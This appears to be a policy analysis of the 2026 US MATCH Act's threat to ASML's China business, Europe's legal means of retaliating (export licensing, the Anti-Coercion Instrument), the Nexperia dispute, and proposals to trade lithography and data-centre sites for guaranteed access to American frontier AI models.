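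### The cost to ASML and the effect on China

Estimates of ASML's losses range from about $1 billion to $9 billion a year, mainly because they count different things. IO+ puts the usual estimate of lost service revenue at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, and the loss at up to $9 billion if ASML lost all its sales in China. A second IO+ article, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), reports an estimate in between from ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, who expects revenue to fall by 14% to 15% and operating income by 16% to 17%.

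The article describes 15% of ASML's 2025 revenue, or €4.9 billion, as the cost of a full servicing ban. That figure must also include lost machine sales, because it is more than half of what ASML earned worldwide from servicing and upgrading machines. The $9 billion estimate looks too high now, because China's share of ASML's revenue fell to 19% in the first nine months of 2026. Dassen's range seems the most plausible for the bill as its sponsors wrote it. The softer servicing rule could reduce the loss, and ASML might sell some of the machines to other customers.

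The act's supporters want to slow China's production of AI chips, and the servicing provisions are the more important part of the bill for that purpose. By one estimate, Chinese factories already have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough for three years of expansion, according to IO+, but without ASML's maintenance the share of usable chips would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months. This is one of the few public estimates of its kind, and it is also relevant to Europe's own options, because EUV machines are more delicate than DUV machines and would probably deteriorate at least as fast without maintenance from ASML.

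The chips that SMIC makes for Huawei with DUV machines are already expensive. Industry insiders estimate that about 40% of them are usable, compared with a normal 80%. David Dai of Bernstein, a brokerage, thinks Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits further with the tools they have. This supports the case for the act because it suggests that existing controls work and that closing the gaps would keep China behind.

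Opponents reply that a cut-off would speed up the development of Chinese machines. Chinese companies' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China has risen from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter. If ASML had to abandon its machines there, a Chinese lithography company could hire ASML's local engineers and take the machines apart. Representative John Moolenaar, a sponsor of the act, argues that China will use ASML's machines to build up its own industry and push ASML out in any case. The evidence is consistent with both arguments, which differ mainly on how much faster China would move under a ban. A ban would also hurt buyers of ordinary chips. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it could not expand production without new DUV machines.

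### The claim that an EUV machine reached China

The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, added to the pressure in the summer of 2026 by suggesting that an EUV machine might have reached China. ASML denied this and said it had never shipped China any component designed specially for such a machine. A complete machine weighs about 180 tonnes, so it would be hard to move secretly.

The Commerce Department has not said whether it has any evidence, according to Verdict's *ASML asserts compliance with China export controls on EUV machines*. The article also cites a December 2025 Reuters report that Chinese researchers, led by former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine. Parts or knowledge could therefore have reached China even if a complete machine did not. On the public evidence, ASML's denial is more credible than the claim, but the claim helps the MATCH Act's sponsors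 even if it is false, because it suggests that Dutch controls let restricted technology through.

### The European response

The Dutch government began by lobbying in Washington, where its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, met Lutnick and members of Congress in June and called it "exceptional" for a Dutch minister to take such concerns to Congress, according to The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026). Other European governments did little for months, hoping that Trump, who has been fairly relaxed about chip exports, would keep the act from passing.

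EU trade ministers discussed the matter on 30 November, when the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, joined their meeting by video. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". ABC Color's *La UE pide a EE. UU. que no le imponga limitar exportaciones* ("The EU asks the US not to make it limit exports", 2026) reports that quite a few ministers raised the act with Greer, who was willing to keep talking. According to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*, Sjoerdsma said his colleagues had agreed that it was a European problem, and the French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said the EU would "have a response" if European companies suffered.

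The ministers did not say what that response would be. Forissier told Bloomberg that every EU instrument remained available but that France would not act impulsively, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA* ("Europe faces a new trade conflict with the US"), which draws on Politico, reports that Šefčovič privately asked the ministers to be discreet to avoid provoking Washington. The EU did not want to spoil its other business with Greer. A week earlier, Washington had announced new tariffs on 14 economies, including the EU, and about €22 billion of European exports still faced tariffs above the 15% ceiling the two sides had agreed in 2025.

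In the following days, Dutch members of parliament warned Congress in a letter that the act could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect, as The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports. The cabinet sent its own letter, which Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced on 4 December. When reporters asked whether the government would use ASML's position to put pressure on the United States, Jetten would not say but ruled nothing out, according to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML* ("Cabinet too sends Americans urgent letter about ASML restrictions"). His answer was far from a threat, but it is about as close as a Dutch prime minister has come to threatening to withhold machines.

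Europeans also had trouble finding someone to bargain with. The White House told them that the act was Congress's idea. When Politico asked Ricketts whether he would change the act to protect European industry, he said no. Jetten planned to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, but Congress might have settled the text by then.

The commentary by amuse on X opposes the act because it would limit the offers Trump could make in this kind of meeting. He can now offer the Dutch looser controls in return for something else. But limiting his offers can also strengthen his bargaining position. If the law obliges the Commerce Department to act at the deadline, the Dutch can no longer hope that Washington will decide the dispute isn't worth pursuing.

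### How to tell whether the resistance worked

If Congress dropped the act from the defence bill at this late stage, or changed it to let the president decide whether to extend controls, Europeans would have some reason to claim success, but they would have to share the credit with American companies. Applied Materials and other toolmakers earn an even larger share of their revenue in China than ASML does, and American companies can influence Washington through lobbyists and voters. The softer servicing rule is also hard to interpret because it helps all of these companies. A concession that benefited ASML and no American company would be better evidence of European influence.

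If the act became law around 20 December 2026 with the House's deadlines, the Dutch would have until mid-August 2027 to comply, or mid-October with the extension. Observers could then judge Dutch resistance much better by which machines ASML could still sell and repair in China than by who issued the licences. The Dutch might avoid American jurisdiction by adopting the American rules, as they did in September 2024. Both governments could call that a success, though Washington would have obtained everything it asked for. The Dutch government prefers to judge exports case by case. If American officials accepted such a system as equivalent, and it still allowed substantial sales or maintenance, the resistance would have achieved something.

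Outsiders would still not know whether Washington had yielded to a threat, to an ally's arguments or to its own toolmakers. The best evidence may again come from interviews with the officials who made the decision, after they have left office.

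## Who in Europe could decide to withhold equipment

Jetten declined to rule out using ASML's position against Washington, but he didn't say whether his government could lawfully do so. A Dutch minister decides whether ASML's machines may leave the EU, but can refuse only for reasons such as security, not to win concessions. The EU can retaliate openly for commercial reasons, but only after its member states have voted that a foreign government is coercing the EU or one of its members.

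### Grounds for refusing an export licence

The EU alone sets trade policy towards the rest of the world, and its general rule is that companies may export freely. The main exception is for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), sets a common list of goods that need an export licence, but national authorities grant the licences. The list runs from nuclear materials to electronics and lasers, according to the summary in EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*. It also includes EUV machines.

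A government can also control goods that are not on the list for reasons of public security (including the prevention of terrorism) or human rights, and other member states may then apply the same control, as Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2021) explains. The Netherlands used this power to impose its DUV restrictions in 2023.

The minister's control also depends on the destination. The EU gives exporters a standing authorisation to send most listed goods to a few close partners, including the United States and Japan. Taiwan and South Korea are not among them, so ASML needs Dutch licences to deliver EUV machines there. The minister therefore has the most direct control over machines bound for these two countries, although the Netherlands has no dispute with either.

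The minister almost certainly could not refuse a licence purely to retaliate against Washington. The regulation's preamble, reproduced by EU Monitor, ties export controls to international commitments on non-proliferation, regional peace, security and human rights. Dutch administrative law forbids an authority from using a power for any purpose other than the one it was granted for. ASML could challenge a refusal in court, and anything the minister had said publicly about access to AI models would be evidence against the government. Arend Jan Boekestijn, a Dutch historian and former member of parliament, also concludes that Dutch export law offers no basis for commercial retaliation (*Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS*, "Europe must try to enforce reciprocity from the US", 2026).

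A minister who could make a security case would have more legal freedom to withhold equipment. Licensing authorities may weigh national foreign and security policy, and in 1995 the Court of Justice accepted in the Werner case that a serious disturbance to foreign relations can affect a country's security. Governments also combine security with other motives. When the Netherlands announced its DUV controls in 2023, Schreinemacher gave parliament three aims: preventing undesirable uses such as military ones, avoiding strategic dependencies, and preserving Dutch technological leadership. The legal scholar Sara Poli judged in *Reinforcing Europe's Technological Sovereignty Through Trade Measures* (2023) that the Dutch had stayed within their powers, though she thinks governments should co-ordinate such decisions at EU level.

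American officials don't need to be so careful. The US export-control law of 2018 openly allows controls that strengthen American industry or preserve the country's technological lead. ECFR's *The power of control* calls the EU framework "much more confined". A Dutch minister who argued that Europe's cyber defences suffer while Washington withholds the best models would also have to explain why an EUV machine at TSMC had become a danger to Europe after years of approved sales.

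The Dutch government has a further reason not to try. In May 2026 Sjoerdsma told parliament that export policy is neutral between countries, that officials judge each application on its merits, and that export control is not an export ban (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2026). These principles are the core of the Dutch case against the MATCH Act, which the government could hardly keep making if it refused machines to Taiwan to punish Washington.

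### How the Anti-Coercion Instrument works

The EU does have a law for commercial retaliation, the Anti-Coercion Instrument (*Regulation (EU) 2023/2675*, 2023). It adopted the law after China boycotted Lithuanian goods because Lithuania had let Taiwan open a representative office under its own name. Only the EU may use the instrument. A member state may not take trade countermeasures by itself, even if it is the only target.

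Under the instrument, economic coercion occurs when a foreign state applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act, and thereby interferes in their "legitimate sovereign choices". The Commission and the Council, where the national governments vote, must also consider how severe the measure is, whether the foreign state has a legitimate and internationally recognised concern, and whether it first tried in good faith to settle the matter.

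The table shows how long the procedure could take if the MATCH Act became law on 20 December 2026 and the Commission opened a case that day.

| Step | Who decides | Usual limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examining the foreign measure | Commission | 4 months | 20 April 2027 |
| Finding that it is coercion | Council, by qualified majority | 10 weeks | 29 June 2027 |
| Talks, and deciding whether to respond | Commission | 6 months | 29 December 2027 |
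| Countermeasures take effect | Commission, with a committee of member states | 3 months | 29 March 2028 |

On that timetable, the EU could declare the act coercive about seven weeks before the likely Dutch deadline in mid-August 2027, but its countermeasures might come seven months after that deadline. The EU could move faster, because the timetable's periods are upper limits. If the coercion is only a threat, the EU can also adopt countermeasures in advance, to apply from the day the foreign state carries it out. That would suit the MATCH Act, since everyone would know the date.

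A qualified majority requires 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four states with more than 35% of the population can block it, so Germany, Italy, Poland and any one other member state could prevent a finding of coercion. The countermeasures need a second vote, in the committee. If the committee reaches no qualified majority for or against them, the Commission cannot adopt them, but it can amend the proposal or take it to an appeal committee.

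The possible countermeasures include tariffs and limits on foreign companies' access to public contracts, financial markets and intellectual property rights. They also include export charges, export restrictions, including "on goods subject to export control", and measures affecting services, which could presumably cover machine maintenance. The instrument therefore provides a legal basis for withholding lithography machines, which the Dual-Use Regulation does not.

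It also limits how the EU could use that power, because a response may not exceed the injury. The MATCH Act could cost ASML up to €4.9 billion a year. ASML sold €8.4 billion of machines in the third quarter of 2026, and the United States bought 13% of them, or about €4.4 billion a year at that rate. A ban on selling ASML machines to the United States would therefore be roughly proportionate by value, though it would harm American chip factories by more than the price of the machines.

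A ban on deliveries to Taiwan and South Korea would be much harder to justify. The instrument lets the EU set aside its trade obligations only towards the country responsible for the coercion, which would be neither of these two. Both belong to the World Trade Organization and could bring a case there. American labs depend mainly on chips from Taiwan and South Korea, so a ban on deliveries to the United States, which the EU would have the clearest legal right to impose, would hurt the labs least.

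The Commission must also prefer measures that are effective and spare European companies, so it would probably consider restricting American services or access to public contracts long before restricting ASML's exports.

### The model cut-off and the MATCH Act compared

The June 2026 order that cut Europeans off from Anthropic's best models fits the definition of coercion poorly. It restricted trade, but the US government wasn't asking Europe for anything, and no decision by the EU or the Dutch government would have ended it. Boekestijn also thinks that withholding models does not by itself meet the definition. The order lasted only 18 days, and the Commission's examination alone can take four months.

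This would change if Washington demanded weaker European AI rules in return for restoring access, as Draghi feared. It would then be using a trade measure to change a European law. Lutnick made a similar demand in November 2025, when he linked lower steel tariffs to looser EU digital rules. In *US Coercion and EU Responses*, the political scientist Joachim Schild considers that coercion and discusses using the instrument in response.

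The MATCH Act contains such a demand. The American controls it threatens are a trade measure meant to make the Dutch government adopt a particular rule on a matter that national governments decide.

Washington could reasonably reply that keeping advanced chips from the Chinese military is a recognised security concern, which European governments say they share, and that the act provides for months of diplomacy before any American controls apply. Both points count in Washington's favour under the instrument's criteria, but the diplomacy is weak evidence of good faith because one side has already fixed the result and the penalty. The case for calling the act coercive looks strong, though no court has interpreted the instrument's definition of coercion.

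Dutch politicians debated this in 2023, when the United States began requiring its own licences for two of ASML's machines. Schreinemacher argued that the instrument did not apply because the American rule wasn't directed against the Netherlands, and parliament rejected a motion from the pro-European party Volt to invoke it. According to IO+'s *ASML, The Netherlands or the EU*, the geopolitics analyst Frans-Paul van der Putten disagreed, since Washington was now deciding which machines could leave the country. Schreinemacher had a better case than her successor would have today, because the 2023 rule imposed American licences without formally requiring the Dutch to do anything, whereas the MATCH Act would set them a deadline.

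In June 2026 Sjoerdsma told parliament that European law offers several ways to soften the effect of foreign laws, but he would not speculate about using any of them against the MATCH Act (Sjoerdsma, *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*, 2026). One option is the EU's Blocking Statute of 1996, which forbids European companies from obeying certain foreign laws. If it were applied to the MATCH Act, ASML would have to choose between breaking European law and losing its American parts.

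### Why the votes are hard to find

The EU has never used the Anti-Coercion Instrument. GMF's *The EU’s Anti Coercion Instrument* describes it as powerful but untested. Officials in Brussels discussed it again when President Trump threatened eight European countries with additional 10% tariffs over Greenland, but he withdrew the threat.

Economic coercion usually hurts only a few member states, but all of them are exposed if the EU retaliates. Lukas Schaupp's GTPO paper *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* counts 27 publicly documented episodes of coercion against member states since 2016. The broadest hit seven states, fewer than half of the 15 needed for a finding of coercion, and 12 of the EU's 27 members do not appear in the data. The MATCH Act would fit this pattern. It would hurt the Netherlands most, and Germany through ASML's suppliers, but at least 13 other governments would have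 to support a finding that risked American tariffs on their own exports.

Schaupp would let the Commission make the finding and have governments vote only on the countermeasures, because the finding alone does the other country no harm. Fear of retaliation then couldn't end a case before anyone had proposed countermeasures. The change wouldn't help much if the same governments then voted against every countermeasure. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, call the real constraint political rather than technical. Wolf (2026), in *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance*, sees a more practical problem, which is that the EU still has no clear guidelines for applying countermeasures.

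France and Germany proposed a faster trade tool in October 2026. The Commission's countermeasures would pass unless a qualified majority opposed them, and German officials spoke of acting within days, according to The Straits Times' *France, Germany push for EU rapid-response trade tool*. Opponents would need 15 states to block a measure, instead of four. But the proposal is aimed mainly at China and is not yet law.

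The governments' reactions to the MATCH Act suggest more sympathy for the Dutch than readiness to fight. France and Ireland supported the Netherlands at the November meeting of trade ministers, while Poland's deputy minister, Michał Baranowski, asked both sides to co-operate on China instead of threatening each other (UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in dispute with US over ASML equipment maker*). France's position has shifted somewhat since 2023, when, according to Tobias Gehrke of ECFR, it wanted export decisions to remain a national matter.

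### What ASML and its partners want

ASML would be the first to lose money from any decision to withhold its machines. Its EUV sales in 2025 were more than twice what it might lose each year under the MATCH Act. A ban limited to the United States would cost it much less, because other customers are waiting for machines.

ASML publicly argues that governments should let it sell. Fouquet has warned that further restrictions would speed up China's own development and could create a stronger competitor (Bakolia, *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*). He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the reasoning applies equally to a European ban on sales to American customers. Proposals for European retaliation tend to target ASML's sales, whichever country they are aimed at. In October 2025, ECFR researchers suggested restricting DUV machines in response to China's rare-earth controls, when ASML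 was earning €2.4 billion a quarter in China (Tom's Hardware, *European think tank suggests punitive DUV machine export ban*).

ASML's suppliers, such as Zeiss and Trumpf, would lose orders along with it. The German government couldn't easily stop their deliveries to ASML, because most controlled goods move between member states without a licence. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix would lose machines in a dispute they had no part in, and would have good reason to support a second supplier afterwards.

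The Dutch government is more willing to discuss a response than the company is. Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not simply be told what to do". If the act passes, he intends first to ask the American administration not to enforce it, and then to consider with the EU whether countermeasures are necessary. That order is sensible for a country whose largest technology company depends on American parts.

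ASML also invested €1.3 billion in the European AI company Mistral in 2025, becoming its largest shareholder, and another €400 million in September 2026 to keep a stake of about 11%, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). Fouquet presented the first investment as a business decision that would bring AI into ASML's products to benefit its customers and allow joint research, not as a step towards European independence. The investment gives ASML some interest in a European alternative to American models, but its customers in Asia and America matter far more to its income.

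ASML and Mistral now have a more openly political project. On 3 December 2026, at the end of a Paris summit, Macron and Jetten announced the Tech Creators Coalition of Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. The two companies are to develop European computing capacity for advanced models, and four of the coalition's members plan large chip-design centres. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that the French presidency predicts its own initiative will add up to €150 billion a year to European output by 2030–2035.

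Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth just over €3 billion in total. If the companies spent all of that on AI data centres, it would pay for less than a tenth of a gigawatt at Patel's price of $50 billion per gigawatt. The coalition's members asked for lighter European regulation instead of subsidies. Von der Leyen told the summit that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technology over the past year, but the projects are meant to build European capacity, and none involves withholding anything.

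### Nexperia: what happened when a minister acted alone

The Dutch government's intervention in Nexperia in 2025 shows how quickly a minister can use emergency powers over a chip company, and how quickly another country can respond, although it was not an export ban. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors, and cars contain hundreds of them. Its owner is the Chinese company Wingtech, which the United States put on its export blacklist in December 2024. American officials told the Dutch in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, to avoid being blacklisted too. On 29 September the United States extended the blacklist to subsidiaries at least half owned by blacklisted companies.

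On 30 September the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used this way before. His order let him block or reverse decisions by Nexperia's management for up to a year. He said he was preventing the loss of knowledge and production that Europe would need in an emergency, and denied acting at Washington's request. Nexperia's other managers separately petitioned a court in Amsterdam, which suspended Zhang and then placed almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management.

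China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged about 70% of the company's chips. The public did not learn what China was retaliating against until 12 October, when the Dutch government announced its order.

The chips cost cents, but carmakers can't finish a car without them, and approving a substitute takes months. The European carmakers' association warned that stocks would run out within weeks. Volkswagen said it could not rule out stoppages, and the suppliers Bosch and ZF cut working hours at German plants. Honda, which had even less to do with the dispute, stopped a factory in Mexico. The companies had no say in Karremans's decision, and their governments had little influence over it.

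Relief came partly from a deal between the United States and China, in which Europeans had no part. After Trump and Xi met on 30 October, China began to exempt chips for civilian use, and the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, calling it a gesture of goodwill. The court's measures stayed in force, so Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia. By then the company had split in two. The Dutch side had stopped sending wafers to the factory in Dongguan, saying that it had not been paid, and the Chinese side was refusing instructions from Nijmegen. Carmakers were still warning of shortages that winter.

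## Proposals to trade supplies for access to frontier models

The Nexperia dispute eased after Washington and Beijing made a deal without the Europeans. Several writers want Europe to make its own deal with the United States, called reciprocal access, which would exchange European supplies for guaranteed access to frontier models. Europe can offer this without refusing a licence or accusing anyone of coercion, so it avoids most of the legal obstacles to withholding machines. It would face those obstacles again if the United States broke the agreement and Europe wanted to respond, a case that most of the proposals barely cover.

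### What each side would give and get

*Europe 2031* recommends a small coalition led by the Netherlands, Germany and France, with countries such as Norway, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. In *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, Judith Dada, a venture capitalist who co-wrote *Europe 2031*, lists what each country would contribute, including the Dutch, Korean and Japanese chokepoints, energy from Canada, France and Norway, German industrial data, and British talent and expertise in AI security. Dada thinks a single country's position is fragile, because new technology could make it worthless and American power might outweigh it anyway. European governments would also make their countries the best place for American companies to build data centres, in return for access agreements covering science, cyber-defence and military uses.

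In *Import Imperatives*, Anton Leicht argues that governments should treat AI as a strategic import. European companies mostly rent models on standard terms that the young companies that provide them can change at will. Leicht proposes framework agreements between governments and labs that would cover the government's own use and set conditions for contracts with private firms. The agreements would combine local data centres with models that run abroad, so that no single supplier could cut off all access.

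Leicht matches the remedies to three levels of risk. If a lab raises prices or sells a weaker version, customers need to be able to switch, so their software should work with several models and their data centres should not depend on one lab. If a lab diverts scarce capacity to its own training or to customers at home, buying from several labs and locations helps, as does having some domestic compute. Leicht suggests preparing for a complete cut-off with secure data centres for national-security work and a developer such as Mistral as a shared fallback for European allies.

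Before the June 2026 order, Leicht described a complete cut-off as a nuclear option that would ruin the exporting country's credibility for a long time. The order was much narrower and did little visible diplomatic damage. The Commission joined Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI supply chains, on or shortly before 25 June, while the order was still in force (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

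ECFR's *Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy* proposes that the EU bargain as a bloc. The EU could offer lithography exports in return for compute to train European models and access to the best models developed elsewhere. It could also use its leverage to deter labs from selling Europe downgraded versions. ECFR counts industrial data and manufacturing as further leverage, since a company whose AI designs a new drug still needs a factory to make it. The proposal depends on broad agreement among member states, and ECFR acknowledges that they may be unwilling to use lithography because the Dutch would bear the cost. When the Biden administration restricted AI chip exports to 18 member states in January 2025, the EU's reaction was muted.

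Boekestijn proposes the most direct exchange. Europe would get the most advanced American models and AI chips, the United States would keep its access to ASML's machines, including maintenance and upgrades, and the two would agree on restrictions on exports to China. If Washington refused, Europe would stop supplying the machines to the United States. If that failed too, Europe would negotiate secretly with Xi for rare earths, offering ASML machines that would not give the Chinese military the fastest chips.

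The United States already has the machines it would receive in Boekestijn's exchange, so the offer amounts to a threat to take them away. The Chinese alternative would give Europe rare earths, which wouldn't replace the access to frontier models it had lost. Washington could also obstruct the deliveries through its controls on American parts, and Boekestijn acknowledges the dependence on those parts.

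Chatham House suggests that countries with a specialised strength negotiate directly with frontier labs, offering that strength in exchange for long-term access to models or compute. This would work better for electricity or industrial data than for lithography, because labs don't buy lithography machines. For countries that choose to align with a superpower, Chatham House recommends agreements between governments that specify what access is guaranteed and when it can be suspended. It also advises some countries to set money aside and negotiate with alternative suppliers in advance.

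Governments proposed the "trusted partners" scheme, which did not involve trading supplies. According to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*, allied representatives raised it with Howard Lutnick at a dinner on 15 June, at the start of the G7 summit in Evian. The scheme would give approved countries or companies access to the most advanced American models, which the representatives argued would help allies defend themselves against cyberattacks by rivals such as China. Nieuws.nl's *EU en VS bespreken toegangsregeling tot geavanceerde AI, meldt FT* (2026) ("EU and US discuss access arrangement for advanced AI, FT reports") confirms that the EU discussed such an arrangement with Washington.

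Two days later, von der Leyen told Trump and the heads of several labs that sharing the best models was in both sides' interest, as The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports. They reached no agreement. Trusted status would also have had a weakness, because a country that gives nothing in exchange has no leverage if the US later decides to stop sharing its models.

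| Proposal | Who joins | What Europe gives | What Europe gets | What counts as a breach | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe 2031 and Dada | Small coalition of supplier countries | Joint use of chokepoints, data-centre sites | Guaranteed access to frontier models | Not defined | Not defined |
| Leicht | Governments, labs and cloud companies | Long-term custom, backed by chokepoints | Several layers of access | Overcharging, throttling or a cut-off | Switching supplier, domestic compute, fallback model |
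| ECFR | The whole EU | Lithography, data, manufacturing | Compute and undegraded models | Cut-offs, not defined further | Retaliation, not specified |
| Boekestijn | Europe and the United States | ASML machines and servicing | Models and AI chips | Refusing access | No machines for the United States, then talks with China |
| Chatham House | A country and a lab or superpower | Specialised capabilities, energy, market access | Long-term access | For the parties to define | Alternative suppliers |
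| Trusted partners | Countries or companies that Washington approves | Stronger defence against shared rivals | The most advanced models | Not defined | Not defined |

### Data-centre sites as a bargaining asset

European governments can help provide the land, electricity and permits that labs short of compute need. Dada wants Europe to raise its share of the world's AI compute from 5% to 20% within five years, by bringing in "tens of gigawatts". The 20% target is hard to reconcile with that amount of capacity. At the growth rate in the project's forecast, the world total would rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 1,500 five years later, so a 20% share would be about 300 gigawatts. Sixty gigawatts would be 20% of the world total only if growth slowed to about 60% a year.

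Sixty gigawatts would also cost about $3 trillion at Patel's price of $50 billion per gigawatt. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that the EU expects to mobilise around €30 billion for seven "AI gigafactories", which are large, publicly supported computing sites. At Patel's price, that would pay for two-thirds of a gigawatt, so American companies would have to pay for most of the expansion.

A company can choose another country before it builds a data centre, but it can't move a finished one, so the host then has some power over the company through taxes, permits and the electricity supply. But accelerators age quickly, and without new American chips the host would gradually be left with outdated equipment.

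Even a new data centre doesn't guarantee access to a model. An accelerator in Frankfurt can run Fable 5 only if the lab has loaded the model's weights onto it. The lab can keep the weights encrypted, hold the keys in California and delete the copy remotely. A German court could order the lab to keep serving customers, but employees who obeyed might face prison in the United States. If the German government seized the building, it would have the accelerators but not the model.

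Europe could, however, use the accelerators to run an open-weight model. A one-gigawatt site has about 500,000 accelerators at 2 kilowatts each, enough to run some 31,000 copies of Mistral Large 4 at 16 accelerators per copy. A hosting agreement could therefore give Europeans the right to rent the machines at a fixed price whenever the lab suspended its service. This would improve Europe's fallback, though it wouldn't restore access to the frontier model. Washington might respond by forbidding American companies to service the chips, but the chips would probably keep working for some time.

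The United Arab Emirates has already tried offering sites. Chatham House describes the country as the first foreign partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, and says it used its money, energy and geopolitical position to gain access to advanced models. After the June order, Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios (*Trump puts allies on notice*) that trusted partners should help design such controls rather than have controls imposed on them. The order concerned Anthropic and didn't test the Emirates' arrangement with OpenAI, but Sharaf evidently did not think that hosting data centres had guaranteed access.

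### What the European market can buy

Europe could threaten to exclude American labs from its market, or it could promise to buy more from them. A threat would target the wrong party, since the labs want to sell and the US government stopped them. It could also reopen the dispute over tariffs. When the Commission fined Google in July 2026, Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the same day that recent European actions were creating uncertainty for the Turnberry Agreement, the 2025 tariff deal (*Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*, published by USTR (2026)). Washington would probably react more strongly if Europe excluded a frontier lab.

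*EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports a warning from Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, that limits on frontier models could harden Europe's attitude by feeding fears that outsiders can switch off critical technology. European customers might then choose other suppliers even where American models were better, which would penalize the labs without any vote. The labs would lose money, but over years, and Europeans would also be worse off because they would be using weaker models.

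Dada proposes making the European market more valuable to labs by reforming labour law. It recommends the Danish model, in which firms can reorganise work more easily while displaced workers get retraining and generous income support. Faster adoption would give labs more European revenue to lose, but it would also deepen Europe's dependence on them, which would give them leverage over Europe. The reform may be worth making for economic reasons, but it would be a slow way to gain leverage.

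A government can offer a large purchase much sooner. The EU's August 2025 trade deal with the United States included the purchase of $40 billion of American AI chips, along with security standards to stop technology leaking to countries of concern (Bermingham, 2025, *EU to curb AI chip flows to China*). The Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* describes European commitments to buy chips and invest in the United States as attempts to avoid higher tariffs and export controls. The EU used some of its purchasing power without getting a commitment on frontier models that could have prevented the June cut-off.

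Europe would also have to decide how much of its public procurement to reserve for its own companies. In a joint statement published by the Dutch government in September 2026, France and the Netherlands supported procurement rules that favour European content. A ministry can divide its spending between Mistral and an American lab, but it can't promise the same contract to both. Leicht opposes requirements to use domestic models because they would leave public bodies and companies with weaker tools.

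### A sample agreement

"Guaranteed access" is too vague to enforce, because a lab could keep the service running but provide an old model, a weaker version or too little capacity. The table sets out a hypothetical agreement between the EU, the Netherlands, the United States and the American labs. It defines access relative to what American customers get, and adds some promises that apply even when Americans lose access too.

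| Question | Term | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Every model available to American customers, in the same version; restricted models go to equivalent European users | Independent testers use American and European accounts |
| How soon? | The same day for public models, within 30 days for restricted ones | Release and access dates |
| How much capacity? | In a shortage, Europeans lose no larger a percentage than Americans | Audited usage records |
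| At what price? | No more than a similar American customer pays | Confidential comparison of contracts |
| When may access stop? | Only for a specific security danger, with written reasons, and for at most 14 days without both governments' consent; older models stay available | Dates and written notices |
| What does Europe give? | Priority for factories in the United States in ASML deliveries and servicing; data-centre sites and electricity | Delivery and connection dates |
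| What follows a breach? | Payments and the right to rent idle data centres; then loss of priority and new sites | An arbitration panel rules within 30 days |

Priority delivery of ASML's machines to American factories would give the United States something it doesn't already have, unlike a promise to continue ordinary sales. Losing that priority would mainly penalize American factories, so an American breach would not cut off TSMC's factories in Taiwan or the Korean memory makers. But those manufacturers would wait longer for machines while both sides kept the agreement. ASML would also have to agree, or the Dutch government would need legal authority to set the company's delivery order.

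Testing for a downgraded version takes more work than comparing release dates. Suppose testers run n tasks through an American account and n similar tasks through a European one, and the same model solves 60% of them. In 95% of such comparisons, the difference between the two success rates would be smaller than

1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / n)

With 1,000 tasks the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so a lab could provide a version two points worse and probably escape notice. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 18,000 tasks. The testers would have to keep the tasks secret, or a lab could recognise the test and serve the better version.

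The capacity rule is meant for rationing like that in Europe 2031, which imagines the United States halving most European countries' allocation from American cloud companies in 2029. Suppose a lab serves 60 units of computing to Americans, 20 to Europeans and 20 to everyone else, then needs 25 units for a training run. Cutting every group by a quarter would leave the Europeans with 15 units. If the lab cuts them to 10 instead, it owes them 5. Leicht warns that exporters can always blame a shortage on constraints outside the contract, so auditors would need to see the lab's total capacity as well as its European sales.

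A promise of equal treatment alone is too weak. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 and restored it worldwide on 1 July. Americans lost access too, so the shutdown would not have broken such a promise. Under the sample agreement, the 14-day limit would have run out on 26 June, five days before the model returned.

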